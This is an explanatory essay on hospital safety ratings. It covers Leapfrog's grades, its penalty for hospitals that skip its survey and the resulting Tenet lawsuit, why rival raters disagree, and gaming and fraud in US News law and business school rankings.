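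Overall death rates are a hard test for a safety survey because most people who die in hospital die of their illness, and a hospital could prevent many falls and drug errors without changing its death rate much. In 2017, Shawna Smith and colleagues compared the same kind of self-reported scores with more closely related outcomes, the infections and other results that hospitals must report to Medicare, and found little association. Hospitals' scores also clustered near the top of the scale, as one might expect when hospitals grade themselves, though a low score could still pull down the letter grade.

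The studies cast doubt on how much information hospitals' own answers add to the letter grade. The seven measures that only the survey can supply make up about 35% of a participant's grade. Neither study shows that the grade as a whole is uninformative, because half of it now consists of outcomes. An A hospital has fewer recorded infections and injuries than an F hospital partly because the grade counts them.

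Leapfrog relies on a much more flattering estimate. Citing researchers at Johns Hopkins, it has told patients on its website that their risk of preventable death is twice as high at hospitals graded C or lower as at A hospitals. The researchers, Matt Austin and Jordan Derk, estimated in 2019 that the risk of avoidable death was 88% higher at C hospitals than at A hospitals, and 92% higher at D and F hospitals. They also estimated that about 50,000 lives a year could be saved if every hospital performed like an A hospital, a figure Leapfrog still uses.

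These numbers call for more caution than Leapfrog gives them. Austin and Derk worked from harms that are already in the grade, so hospitals with bad grades were bound to come out worse. Austin is also a scientific adviser to Leapfrog. The estimate dates from before 2024, when Leapfrog began to give much lower scores to hospitals that did not answer its survey. After that, an F could partly reflect a failure to answer, and the 92% figure does not measure the risk of dying in a hospital like that.

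### Whether hospitals have improved

Hospitals now come much closer to meeting Leapfrog's original standards. By 2025, 90% of facilities used computerized prescribing and 93% scanned bar codes before giving drugs, according to Leapfrog figures in Particle News (2026). Leapfrog also reported that since fall 2022, central-line bloodstream infections had fallen 50% and urinary infections from catheters had fallen 45%.

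It is hard to know how much of this Leapfrog caused. From 2011 the federal government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records that included computerized prescribing, and Medicare cuts payments to hospitals with high infection rates. Infections also rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, so measuring from 2022 makes the improvement look larger. The letter grades can't show overall progress because Leapfrog compares each hospital with the current average, so a hospital that improves as fast as the others keeps the same score.

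The best evidence that hospitals have improved on something Leapfrog measures comes from its test of prescribing software. Hospital staff enter drug orders, some of them dangerous, for made-up patients, and Leapfrog scores how many of the dangerous orders the software catches. David Classen and colleagues found in 2020 that the average score had risen from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018. The test is a better measure than asking hospitals whether they have the software, and it shows that hospitals with the software could still miss a third of the problems. But the study covers only hospitals that took the test and has no comparison group.

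Leapfrog can run such a test, or collect most of its data on hospital practices, only if hospitals agree to take part. By its own count, participation grew 62% in the ten years to 2024, despite a dip in 2020. Still, 36% of hospitals did not answer in 2023.

### The 2024 rule for missing answers

A hospital that skips the survey is missing seven structure and process measures, and Leapfrog's rules do not allow a grade for a hospital missing more than six. To grade these hospitals, Leapfrog therefore imputes four of the measures and leaves three blank (the ones on safety leadership, feedback and nursing).

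Until 2024 Leapfrog first looked for an older score from the same hospital. If there was none, it used the average of similar hospitals for three of the four measures. The exception was intensive-care staffing, where a silent hospital with an intensive-care unit already got a low score. The trial order describes what changed that fall:

| Measure (out of 100) | Earlier rule, no recent score | Rule from fall 2024 |
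|---|---|---|
| Computerized prescribing | average of similar hospitals | 15 |
| Bar-code checks | average of similar hospitals | 25 |
| Intensive-care staffing | low score | 5 |
| Hand hygiene | average of similar hospitals | 15 |

Each new number was the lowest score of any hospital that had answered on that measure. The four numbers add up to 60 out of 400. The average participant scored 362 in spring 2025, and no participant had the lowest score on all four measures. Leapfrog also cut the period for which an old score could replace a missing one, from at least four rounds of grades to two.

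Leapfrog penalized hospitals for not answering its survey because they had been getting credit for the good practices of hospitals that did answer. A below-average hospital had therefore gained by not answering.

The low scores also counted for more in a nonparticipant's grade. Structure and process measures made up half of the grade. For a participant, that half consisted of the four measures (24% of the whole grade), the three that Leapfrog leaves blank for nonparticipants (11%), and the Medicare measures (15%). For a nonparticipant, Leapfrog dropped the 11% and scaled up the other two groups to fill the half, which raised the weight of the four imputed scores to 50 × 24/39, or about 31% of the whole grade.

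Suppose a hospital that doesn't answer the survey is exactly average on the public measures, and its four imputed scores are each two standard deviations below average. It loses 0.31 × 2 = 0.62 points, which leaves it with 2.38. That is too low for an A, but the cut-off for an F is now 1.837. The imputed scores would have to be almost four standard deviations below average for this hospital to fall below that. Hospitals that didn't answer therefore generally got an F only if they also did badly on the public measures.

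The actual grades fit this. In spring 2025, 902 hospitals that had submitted surveys received an A. No participant received an F. Austin counted two hospitals that got an A despite imputed scores, but the hospitals that later sued said there were none. Leapfrog points to more than 400 non-participants that got better grades than the five hospitals in the lawsuit.

Participation rose from 64% in 2023 to 73% and then 79% after the change. The long-term trend probably explains some of the increase, and the first jump may have come before many hospitals had seen a grade under the new rule. But at least one hospital felt pressure to answer. The University of California, Davis, received a D after not answering the survey, and Patrick Romano, a physician there who also sat on Leapfrog's expert panel, told colleagues that not participating was "the real killer." The hospital resumed answering after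 what he called peer pressure from the university's other hospitals.

### Five hospitals sue

Tenet Healthcare, a for-profit chain, owns five hospitals in Palm Beach County that had stopped answering during the pandemic. One of their chief executives said they needed the staff elsewhere. Their grades fell after the change:

| Hospital | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | Fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delray | D | F | F |
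| Good Samaritan | C | D | D |
| Palm Beach Gardens | C | F | D |
| St. Mary's | C | D | D |
| West Boca | D | F | D |

The hospitals sued on April 30, 2025, under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law. They later dropped their claim for damages and asked only for an injunction. Judge Middlebrooks heard the case without a jury in January 2026 and ruled for the hospitals on March 6.

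The judge found the grades deceptive because Leapfrog presented them as a measure of safety. Leapfrog claimed in its own documents that the grades showed hospitals' safety performance, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey." Its website showed imputed scores on the same kind of gauge as real results, though it had a separate question-mark symbol for hospitals that declined to report. A footnote explained that Leapfrog had assigned a score because the hospital had not reported one, but a marketing professor who testified for the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach the footnote. The full rule was on page 16 of a 26-page document that about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened. Leapfrog also called its method peer-reviewed, which the judge found to be false.

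He also found the grades unfair, because Leapfrog used them to force hospitals to take part. The evidence was mostly Leapfrog's own email. Binder had described the lowest score as "a major incentive to report to the survey." Romano told Leapfrog that if it wanted to penalize hospitals for not answering, it should do so openly. A program manager at Leapfrog conceded at trial that the imputed numbers were "mathematically arbitrary."

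Leapfrog argued that not responding to its survey is informative, because hospitals with bad results have the most reason not to answer. Statisticians call this non-response bias, and the skeptical buyer in the unraveling argument makes the same inference. The judge rejected it on the evidence, because Leapfrog had not checked whether non-participants did worse on the measures it was filling in, and the work involved in the survey was enough to explain why a hospital would skip it. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the inference is wrong. Both the work and a bad record can lead a hospital to skip the survey, and the work is less of a deterrent to a hospital that expects to do well.

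Leapfrog also compared hospitals that don't answer its survey to students who get the right answer but don't show their work. The judge replied that these hospitals had never enrolled in the class. In his view, even a score of zero would mislead people because it would look like a result.

### What the grades did to the hospitals

To win, the hospitals had to show that the grades were likely to harm consumers. Their evidence suggests that some patients do act on a safety grade, which the earlier randomized trial with Leapfrog's data on caesarean deliveries did not find.

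A man with an open finger fracture left West Boca against medical advice after his daughter read the Leapfrog reviews. In a brand survey, the share of people who said they would choose St. Mary's fell from 78% to 55% between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. West Boca's emergency department had about 15% fewer walk-in patients in 2025 than in 2024, while ambulance arrivals fell only 3%. At Delray, walk-ins fell 7% to 8% and ambulance arrivals rose 6%.

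The comparison with ambulances is sensible for the same reason as Pope's check on emergency patients. But the figures came from the chief executives of the hospitals that were suing, and the order contains no figures for similar hospitals whose grades had not changed. The grades also got far more publicity than usual, and an F without it might have much less effect. Local media ran headlines about the worst hospitals in South Florida, and Leapfrog bought Google ads that showed the five hospitals' grades to people who searched for them by name.

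Humana Military, which manages health coverage for military families, wrote to several of the hospitals urging them to address their safety performance. Leapfrog's founders had hoped purchasers would act in roughly this way, but nothing in the letters indicated that Humana knew the hospitals had skipped the survey.

### Would the hospitals have failed anyway?

In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder on the Tenet Healthcare* (2026), Binder calls the disputed rule a nuance that was unlikely to have changed the five hospitals' overall grades, and complains that the trial ignored other evidence that the hospitals were harming patients.

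An expert for each side recalculated the grades. Mark Rule, a consultant testifying for Leapfrog, removed the four imputed scores and moved their weight to the measures Leapfrog had data for, and the hospitals' grades stayed just as poor. Sean Nicholson, a health economist testifying for the hospitals, gave them the average score on all seven missing measures and reached a different conclusion. The judge wrote that the evidence at trial "did not bear out a dispositive answer" on whether the four scores made a meaningful difference.

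The two experts may both have been right. Take a hospital that is 1.2 standard deviations below average on every public measure, and suppose again that the imputed scores are two standard deviations below average:

| Treatment of the missing answers | Calculation | Score | Below 1.837? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leapfrog's 2024 rule | 3 − 0.69 × 1.2 − 0.31 × 2 | 1.55 | yes |
| Rule: leave them out | 3 − 1.2 | 1.80 | yes |
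| Nicholson: use the average | 3 − 0.65 × 1.2 | 2.22 | no |

This hospital would fail even without the penalty because its public record is bad enough. It would avoid failing if it received average marks for everything unseen, but that is the free ride Leapfrog had complained about. The disagreement is therefore over what to assume about a hospital's practices when nobody has measured them.

The judge leaned toward the hospitals on this question, though he did not think the case depended on it. He noted that leaving the scores out, as Rule did, would have given the hospitals too many missing measures to get a grade under Leapfrog's rules. He also thought the drop in grades after the change was the clearest evidence of its effect. The hospitals scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures when they last answered the survey, in 2021. Their network's internal analysis suggested they could have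 received C grades without the imputed scores.

That is decent evidence that 60 out of 400 was wrong, but weaker evidence that the hospitals were safe. The 2021 scores came from the hospitals' own answers and were three years old when the rule changed. Delray and West Boca also already had Ds in spring 2024, when Leapfrog was still giving hospitals that didn't answer average marks on three of the four measures.

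### Grades after the ruling

The injunction covers only the five hospitals. Leapfrog had to take down their last three grades and tell everyone who had paid to license those grades that a court had found them deceptive and unfair. It may not grade the five again by any method that imputes missing answers, weights hospitals that did not respond differently, or lowers a grade because a hospital did not provide data. Even an openly announced penalty, of the kind Romano had suggested, would therefore violate the order.

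Binder told Fierce Healthcare (*Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*) that Leapfrog uses one method for all hospitals, so it would stop grading every hospital the imputation rule affected. In spring 2026 it left 450 hospitals ungraded. The judge had stressed that the expert panel never voted on the rule. Binder replied that such panels work by consensus and that every member had supported the change.

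Binder's main objection is about free speech. The judge treated hospitals as consumers of Leapfrog's grades, partly because they can pay to use the logo, and Binder argues that by the same reasoning a company could sue Moody's for downgrading it. News organizations share some of this concern and backed Leapfrog in the appeals court in September, as reported in Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*. The comparison with Moody's probably goes too far, since much of the ruling rests on what Leapfrog told the public about its grades, and a rater that describes its method accurately would be in a stronger position. The unfairness finding is a bigger threat to other raters, because many of them depend on some penalty for not responding, as CDP does with its F.

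Leapfrog filed a notice of appeal on April 30, while it was still asking Judge Middlebrooks to change his judgment or hold a new trial. He denied that request on June 17. Some reports, including *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (Mayer, 2026), call this the denial of an appeal, but the actual appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The judge also put off the hospitals' request for $10.5 million in legal costs until the appeals are over. Healthcare Dive reported that Leapfrog's lawyers had warned that paying it would "cast a specter of financial ruin" over the group.

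After the ruling, Binder promised a new method for the fall that would let Leapfrog grade every hospital again. But in the grades published on November 18, 2026, 447 hospitals have no grade because they answered neither the 2025 survey nor the 2026 one. Leapfrog graded 2,366 others, giving 900 an A and three an F.

This gives a hospital that expects a D a simple way to avoid it. It is too early to tell whether hospitals are doing so. The number without a grade has barely changed since the spring, and Binder says a record number are reporting, but a hospital that answered in 2025 and stopped in 2026 still received a grade this fall, so any departures would show up only in later editions. Patients who look up one of the 447 now find less than before, even though Medicare's data on its infections and injuries are still public.

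Two days after the fall grades came out, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed his own suit against Leapfrog, and against Binder personally, in a state court in Seminole County. *Florida Sues Leapfrog Over 'Bogus' Grades Given West Boca, Delray Hospitals* (2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint, which repeats much of the hospitals' case and adds a motive. The state alleges that Binder approved the 2024 rule about two weeks after learning that Leapfrog faced a shortfall of roughly $540,000. More participants make the data Leapfrog sells more valuable, as Judge Middlebrooks had also noted. The state further alleges that Leapfrog kept collecting donations for 19 months after Florida refused to renew its registration as a charity.

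None of these allegations has been tested in court. Uthmeier told reporters that the claim that experts had peer-reviewed the grades "was a lie" (Mayer, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog*). The state is seeking restitution and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, or $15,000 if the victims were senior citizens, so Leapfrog could lose far more in this case than it did to the five hospitals.

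## Why hospital raters disagree and awards multiply

A hospital that gets a bad grade from Leapfrog can often point to a good rating from another rater. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) compared what four raters published about 2,384 American hospitals in 2023. Leapfrog gave 153 of them a D, and US News listed 82 of those as "high performing" in at least one procedure or condition.

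### How little the lists overlap

The best-known comparison appeared in the journal *Health Affairs* in 2015. Matt Austin, the Johns Hopkins researcher who also advises Leapfrog, and his colleagues collected ratings that four national raters issued between July 2012 and July 2013: US News's Best Hospitals, Leapfrog's letter grades, a safety score from *Consumer Reports*, and a list of the 100 best hospitals from Healthgrades, a company that rates hospitals on deaths and complications. Because the raters used different scales, Austin's group sorted each rater's hospitals into high, middling and low performers.

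Of the 844 hospitals that at least one of the four raters put in its high group, two raters agreed on 85, three agreed on 3, and all four agreed on none, according to NEJM Journal Watch. More than one rater therefore chose only about 10% of them. HealthExec reports 27 cases in which one rater put a hospital at the top and another put it at the bottom.

The 10% figure overstates the disagreement. Healthgrades' list had only 100 places, so at least 744 of the 844 hospitals could not have been on it even if the raters had agreed completely. Many hospitals were also ineligible for at least one of the ratings. The Hospitalist reports that only 83 hospitals were covered by all four raters, but even among those, none was a high performer in all four ratings.

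Badr and colleagues avoided the problem of short lists by including ordinary hospitals as well as winners. They compared Leapfrog's five letter grades with Medicare's one to five stars, which are a government rating and so not unmandated, but are still useful here. The two ratings matched for 30% of hospitals. They would have matched for 24% if each rater had assigned the same number of each grade at random. The ratings were at least two levels apart for 25% of hospitals, and 87 of the 688 hospitals with an A had one or two stars.

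Exact matching is a strict test, because Leapfrog gives few Ds and Fs while Medicare gives many low star ratings. The two sets of ratings were loosely correlated, at 0.37 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, and shared data may account for some of that. A study of Connecticut hospitals, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Correlation between hospital rating agencies' data*, also found that Leapfrog and Medicare agreed, and attributed this to Leapfrog's use of Medicare's figures.

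### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement comes from raters measuring different things. In *Conflicting Measures of Hospital Quality*, Halasyamani and Davis (2007) compared US News's lists with Hospital Compare, a federal website launched in 2005 that initially showed how often hospitals followed recommended practices, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients. Of US News's 50 best heart hospitals in 2004, 20 were in the top quarter for heart attack care and 14 were below the median. Of 49 hospitals that US News had ranked for lung care, 5 were in the top quarter for pneumonia care and 23 were in the bottom quarter.

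Halasyamani and Davis concluded that the federal measures showed how a hospital handles average cases, while US News tried to show how it handles the hardest ones. The pneumonia measures included starting antibiotics within four hours and advising smokers to quit. A hospital could do badly on both and still be the right place for someone with a rare lung disease, though someone with ordinary pneumonia would have had reason to go elsewhere. HealthLeaders reported that the Cleveland Clinic once had top marks from US News, 46 points out of 100 from *Consumer Reports*, and Leapfrog grades from A to C across its sites.

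Raters that measure the same thing may still be looking at different patients. Whether a surgeon left a sponge or tool inside a patient leaves little room for opinion, yet Badr and colleagues found that Leapfrog recorded such events at 198 hospitals and Healthgrades at 444, with 164 on both lists. The raters probably covered different periods or groups of patients. Raters also favor different kinds of hospital, which treat different kinds of patients. In 2016 many five-star hospitals were very small, including 51 with fewer than 100 beds, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund, while US News's top five were all large academic centers.

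Different methods of risk adjustment can produce opposite ratings of a hospital from the same records. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian, Wolf and Iezzoni, 2010) describes a test in which Massachusetts officials gave four commercial vendors the same data on 2.5 million hospital stays, and each vendor calculated expected deaths. In 2006, 28 hospitals had more deaths than expected by one method, and 12 of those had fewer than expected by at least one other. The vendors also excluded different patients, so the statistical models may not explain all of the disagreement.

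Raters then have to put the measures on a common scale and weight them. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, recalculated the 2021 federal stars of 3,339 hospitals under other reasonable rules. The choice of scale affected the stars most. Medicare, like Leapfrog, scores hospitals by their distance from the average, so a hospital whose emergency visits lasted the average 151 minutes got a zero on a scale from −3 to +3. Barclay and colleagues instead scored waits by whether they were long enough to do harm, and gave the same hospital 99 out of 100. Rescoring every measure in this way changed the stars of 55% of hospitals.

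Changing the weights leaves the top group of hospitals fairly stable, as long as the measures and their scales stay the same. In *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025) drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the 45 measures behind the stars. Each draw put 270 of the 2,700 hospitals in the top tenth, and 244 hospitals made it in at least half of the draws. Overall, 47.7% of hospitals reached the top tenth at least once, but that took only one draw out of 100,000.

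Cut-offs turn small differences into different labels. When Barclay and colleagues gave Medicare's five groups of measures equal weight, hospitals moved only 2.6 percentile points on average, but 24.5% got a different number of stars. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* compared two releases of federal data that covered mostly the same years. On heart attack deaths, 73% of hospitals moved to a different tenth of the ranking and 37% to a different third, though only 2.3% were statistical outliers. Raters also differ in how many hospitals they call excellent. Healthgrades limited its list to 100, while Leapfrog gave an A to 29% of the hospitals in the 2023 comparison.

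Ratings change by several stars less often. When Barclay and colleagues varied all of their rules at once in simulations, 79% of four- and five-star hospitals kept four or five stars. A patient can therefore put some trust in the difference between five stars and two, but very little in the difference between five and four.

### One hospital under two rules

Hillside, an invented hospital, does well with difficult operations but badly at routine safety. Two raters have the same four figures for it, each expressed as standard deviations better (+) or worse (−) than the average hospital. One rater wants to find the best hospital for hard cases, and the other the safest for an ordinary stay.

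| Indicator | Hillside's result | Weight for hard cases | Points | Weight for everyday safety | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after complex surgery | +2.0 | 50% | +1.00 | 10% | +0.20 |
| Specialists and equipment | +1.5 | 30% | +0.45 | 10% | +0.15 |
| Avoiding infections | −1.5 | 10% | −0.15 | 50% | −0.75 |
| Nurses' communication | −1.5 | 10% | −0.15 | 30% | −0.45 |
| Total | | | **+1.15** | | **−0.85** |

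If the four indicators are unrelated and follow a bell curve, Hillside is in the top 3% of hospitals on the first rater's list and the bottom 8% on the second's. If each rater labels the top tenth "excellent" and the bottom tenth "poor," Hillside gets both labels in the same year. Real indicators are usually somewhat related, which makes such reversals rarer.

Averaging the two totals gives Hillside 0.15, close to an ordinary hospital's score, although Hillside is not close to ordinary on any measure. Someone choosing where to have a heart valve replaced would be better off using the first rater's list alone. Researchers at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago have proposed a merger of this kind, which combines five rating systems into one score from 1 to 10 (Medical Xpress, *Quality Composite Rank provides a consumer-friendly, single-digit rating that makes quality data*, 2019). Rush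 is one of the hospitals being rated, so it has an interest in how the scores are combined.

### Rating the raters

In August 2019 *NEJM Catalyst*, a sister publication of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published an article called "Rating the Raters." Six specialists in measuring health care quality, led by the surgeon Karl Bilimoria of Northwestern University, graded US News, Medicare's stars, Leapfrog and Healthgrades. Advisory Board's *'Rating the raters'* (2019) lists their six criteria:

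- scientific acceptability
- the risk of misclassifying a hospital
- transparency
- usability
- importance and impact
- iterative improvement, meaning whether the rater keeps revising its method

The group interviewed people at each rater and let the raters correct a fact sheet about themselves. Each evaluator then gave the raters letter grades, where an A meant little chance of misclassifying a hospital, and the group averaged the grades. US News got a B, Medicare a C, Leapfrog a C− and Healthgrades a D+.

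The article criticized all four for relying on limited data, mostly billing records, for combining measures with little explanation of the weights, and for not submitting their methods to formal peer review. According to Healthcare Dive, the article's main criticism of Leapfrog was that hospitals fill in the survey themselves without a robust audit. The article also criticized Healthgrades for not describing its methods well enough for anyone to replicate them.

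Ben Harder of US News, which had the best grade, called the ideas constructive. Healthgrades said that the article misrepresented its overall award and ignored its awards for particular services. Leapfrog's response was angrier. *Statement by The Leapfrog Group's Leah Binder, President and CEO* (Binder, 2019) called the article an opinion piece that did not explain its standards. Binder said that Leapfrog checks every survey, first by computer and then by an expert, and that more than 1,000 hospitals were going through intensive verification that summer. But she also said that independent reviewers visit only a selection of hospitals, so the two sides were partly arguing about what counts as an audit.

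Binder also said that most of the authors worked for health systems with a history of feuding with raters, which the authors denied. They did disclose other conflicts of interest. Northwestern University's *Hospital ratings systems get low grades from experts* (2019) acknowledges that all six evaluators had a current or past relationship with at least one of the raters, and that Bilimoria had been an unpaid adviser to both US News and Medicare's star program. These two raters received the highest grades. Such ties are hard to avoid because people who know enough to judge a rating have often helped to build one, and the disclosure doesn't show that the ties influenced the grades.

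A subtler bias may matter more. Bilimoria complained that many supposed top hospitals "are not places that most physicians would refer their patients to." If ratings are judged by physicians' referrals, a rater that surveys physicians has an advantage. According to HCPLive, no gold standard exists for a hospital rating, so Bilimoria and his co-authors had to rely on their own judgment. Their grades, like the ratings they criticized, are averages that depend on who does the scoring.

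The argument continued for years. In a list of corrections, The Leapfrog Group (2023) pointed out that two of the article's authors had served on its own expert panel. It also denied that more hospitals were declining its survey and claimed that participation had grown every year since 2000, although its own figures show a dip in 2020.

The raters have changed their methods since 2019, though mostly under pressure from elsewhere. Medicare introduced a new star formula in 2021 and now compares hospitals only with others that report on the same number of quality areas. US News has cut the weight of the physician survey in its adult hospital rankings and, after criticism from physicians, reduced the weight of expert opinion in its children's rankings by 3%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The year that redefined hospital rankings*. Leapfrog stopped grading hospitals that don't answer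 its survey only after the Florida ruling, which also supported the article's complaint about peer review.

### How most hospitals can claim an award

When raters disagree, more hospitals win awards. PBS NewsHour's *How Good Is Your Hospital?* (2013) cites a Kaiser Health News count of more than 1,600 hospitals, a third of the national total, that had won at least one distinction from a major rater the year before. They included 21 of the 24 hospitals around Fort Lauderdale and 19 of the 22 around Baltimore. More than a dozen organizations assessed hospitals in California. By 2019, Northwestern University put the number of so-called "top 100" hospitals at about 1,000.

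A single rater can give out many labels by rating services separately. In the 2023 data, US News rated 1,702 of the 2,384 hospitals (71%) as high performing in at least one procedure or condition, including 108 of the 171 hospitals that Medicare gave one star. In 2026, US News gave an award of some kind to only 16% of the hospitals it evaluated, so it has either become stricter or does not count all of these labels as awards.

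Quality is only one consideration when hospitals choose which distinctions to advertise. NYU Langone did well with Healthgrades but did not use the logo because of the fee. Five raters praised Advocate Christ Medical Center near Chicago, but it licensed none of their awards because its managers were uneasy about raters looking for revenue. *Consumer Reports* barred hospitals from using its scores in marketing. *Chicago Health* reports that hospitals celebrate every award they get, while their quality teams often ignore what one person in the field calls "marketing fluff."

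This selection makes awards less informative. Suppose that one hospital in ten is excellent, and that ten raters each give an award to a tenth of all hospitals. Each rater has a 40% chance of picking any given excellent hospital and a 6.7% chance of picking any other, and the raters make their mistakes independently. If a patient checks one particular rater and finds that a hospital has its award, the chance that the hospital is excellent is 40%. But with ten raters, nearly every excellent hospital and half of the others will have at least one award to advertise. If the patient knows only that a hospital has won at least one award, the chance that it is excellent is 18%.

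Milgrom's skeptical buyer would ask about the nine awards that the billboard leaves out. Most patients cannot easily do the same because they do not know how many raters there are. A patient would learn the most from knowing that a hospital had won nothing, since almost no such hospital in this example is excellent, but hospitals without awards have no reason to mention it.

"Rating the Raters" suggested that the fees raters charge hospitals to advertise their results might make the disagreement worse. Raters that name different winners can together sell to more hospitals than they could if they all agreed. The article raised this as a concern and did not show that any rater had chosen its winners to increase sales. Healthgrades maintains that a hospital has to earn an award and cannot buy one.

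The raters reply that patients need different things. John Santa, who ran the health ratings at *Consumer Reports*, compared hospitals with cars, where buyers benefit from several points of view and competition improves each reviewer. Avery Comarow of US News doubted that any single system could serve everyone. This is a good reply when the raters measure different things. The Lown Institute, a nonprofit, scores hospitals on matters such as community benefit and whom they serve. Its *US News "best" hospitals still falling short on equity* reports that none of the hospitals on US News's Honor Roll made Lown's top 100, so Lown's ratings give new information to people who care about those matters. But readers have to know what each rater measures, and they can't learn that from names such as "America's Best Hospitals" and "100 Top Hospitals." Austin and his colleagues, quoted by the American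 Hospital Association (2015), thought the differences were "likely unclear to most stakeholders."

The reply that patients want different things also cannot explain why raters disagree when they measure the same outcome. US News and Healthgrades both rate hospitals on 30-day survival for particular conditions. Badr and colleagues found that the two gave different scores to 36% of hospitals for bypass surgery, 51% for heart failure and 53% for pneumonia. For pneumonia, 41% of hospitals had scores at least two levels apart.

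## US News law school and university rankings: false data and boycotts

US News has published the dominant law school ranking since 1990, so law schools cannot choose among raters as hospitals do. It has also ranked whole universities since 1983. Both rankings relied heavily on figures that the schools supplied. Investigators' reports and a criminal trial help provide an unusually full record of how some schools misreported those figures.

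### How a ranking changes a law school

The sociologists Espeland and Sauder documented reactivity at law schools in "Rankings and Reactivity" (*American Journal of Sociology*, 2007), for which they interviewed deans, faculty and administrators. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200 in-depth interviews, including some with students. Most of the educators thought the ranking was badly made, yet they had reorganized their schools around it. Espeland and Sauder attribute this to two mechanisms.

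A ranking can become a self-fulfilling prophecy by helping to create the differences it is supposed to measure. Suppose two law schools are equally good, and chance puts one 20th and the other 28th. Applicants with high test scores choose the first, so its median score rises, which helps its rank the next year. Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) describes how its writer chose a law school about 30 years ago by taking the highest-ranked one that admitted him. Past rankings may also affect US News's reputation survey, because some respondents may fall back on last year's list, as may some physicians who vote on hospitals.

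The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. A cheap evening program for future small-town lawyers and a school that trains law professors have little in common, but a ranking lets a reader say that one is 90 places better than the other. Readers don't see qualities that have no indicator. Staff also start to watch tiny differences in the indicators, since a fraction of a point can move a school several places. *Rating the Rankings*, a short article for general readers by Espeland and Sauder in *Contexts*, describes champagne and bonuses at schools that rise and emergency meetings at schools that fall.

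Interviews are good evidence of how managers explain their decisions but weaker evidence of how much change the ranking caused. Some of the trends that administrators blamed on US News, such as scholarships for high test scores, were also spreading through American colleges for other reasons.

### What schools do to rise

Some of the schools' responses to the rankings were improvements. Espeland and Sauder found that schools had put more money and staff into their career offices, which graduates looking for work presumably welcomed. But the staff also spent more time tracking down graduates to fill in the employment figures, which left less time for advising students.

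A school can also move resources toward whatever US News counts. In the clearest case, administrators told Espeland and Sauder that they had shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students whose scores would raise the median. Schools also spent money on glossy brochures for the people who vote in the reputation survey. None of this is dishonest, and a school that recruits stronger students may become a better place to study. Across all schools, though, competing for high scorers mostly changes which school they attend.

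Exploiting a ranking's definitions is closer to cheating. US News used to count only full-time students' test scores, so some schools moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programs. In a class with scores of 155, 158, 160, 163, 165, 167 and 170, the median is 163. If the two lowest scorers enroll part-time, the median of the other five is 165, although the school teaches the same seven people. US News removed this advantage in 2009 by counting part-time students' scores too.

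The University of Illinois law school got permission from the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, to admit some students who had not taken the LSAT, the standard admission test. Admitting students with excellent grades and no LSAT score can raise a school's median grades without lowering its median LSAT score. The ABA later concluded that the school had designed the program mainly to improve its US News rank, according to ABA Journal's *U of Illinois Law School Is Publicly Censured by the ABA*.

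### Fraud at Temple, Villanova and Illinois

The best-documented fraud took place at Temple University's Fox School of Business. The Third Circuit's *United States v. Moshe Porat* recounts that by 2014 Porat, the school's dean, and two colleagues had worked out how US News ranked business programs. They then reported that every student in the online MBA program had taken the GMAT, the business school admission test, when far fewer had. They also falsified figures on admission offers, grades, work experience and student debt.

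The online program rose from 9th to 1st and stayed there for four years, while the part-time program rose from 53rd to 7th. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the higher rankings increased enrollment. Between the 2014–15 and 2017–18 academic years, the online program grew from 133 students to 336 and the part-time program from 88 to 194. The school collected almost $40 million in tuition from the additional students.

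These numbers are also evidence about how applicants use rankings. Pope had to work hard to separate the effect of a hospital's rank from that of its quality. Temple's rank rose because of invented data, so better teaching is an unlikely explanation for the new students. But Porat advertised the ranks on billboards and in emails, and the brief doesn't compare Temple with similar programs, so the figures can't show how much of the growth came from the ranking alone.

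According to Poets&Quants' *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Former Temple Business Dean's Appeal* (2025), John Byrne, who edits a news site about business schools, questioned the 100% figure in a January 2018 article. Other administrators at the school knew the figure was false and had told US News. When US News later resumed ranking the two programs, both ranked 41st, and enrollment fell sharply.

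A federal jury convicted Porat of wire fraud and conspiracy on November 29, 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Temple Business School Dean Convicted of Fraud*. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000. Porat argued on appeal that his students had received what they paid for, an education and a degree. The appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find that they had also paid for the value of a highly ranked program. Porat himself had compared a Fox degree to a rising stock. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

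Villanova's law school in Pennsylvania discovered its fraud in January 2011, when a task force studying the link between LSAT scores and bar passage noticed that the reported scores looked wrong. A letter from the dean, reprinted in Above the Law's *Villanova Might Need A Kiss From Mommy*, says the school had overstated its median LSAT score by two or three points every year from 2005 to 2009. A former dean had directed the misreporting, according to the censure letter described in ABA Journal's *ABA Raps Villanova re Inaccurate Admission Data*. The ABA said the offense could have justified removing the school's accreditation, but it issued only a public censure and ordered audits because Villanova had reported itself and the people responsible had left.

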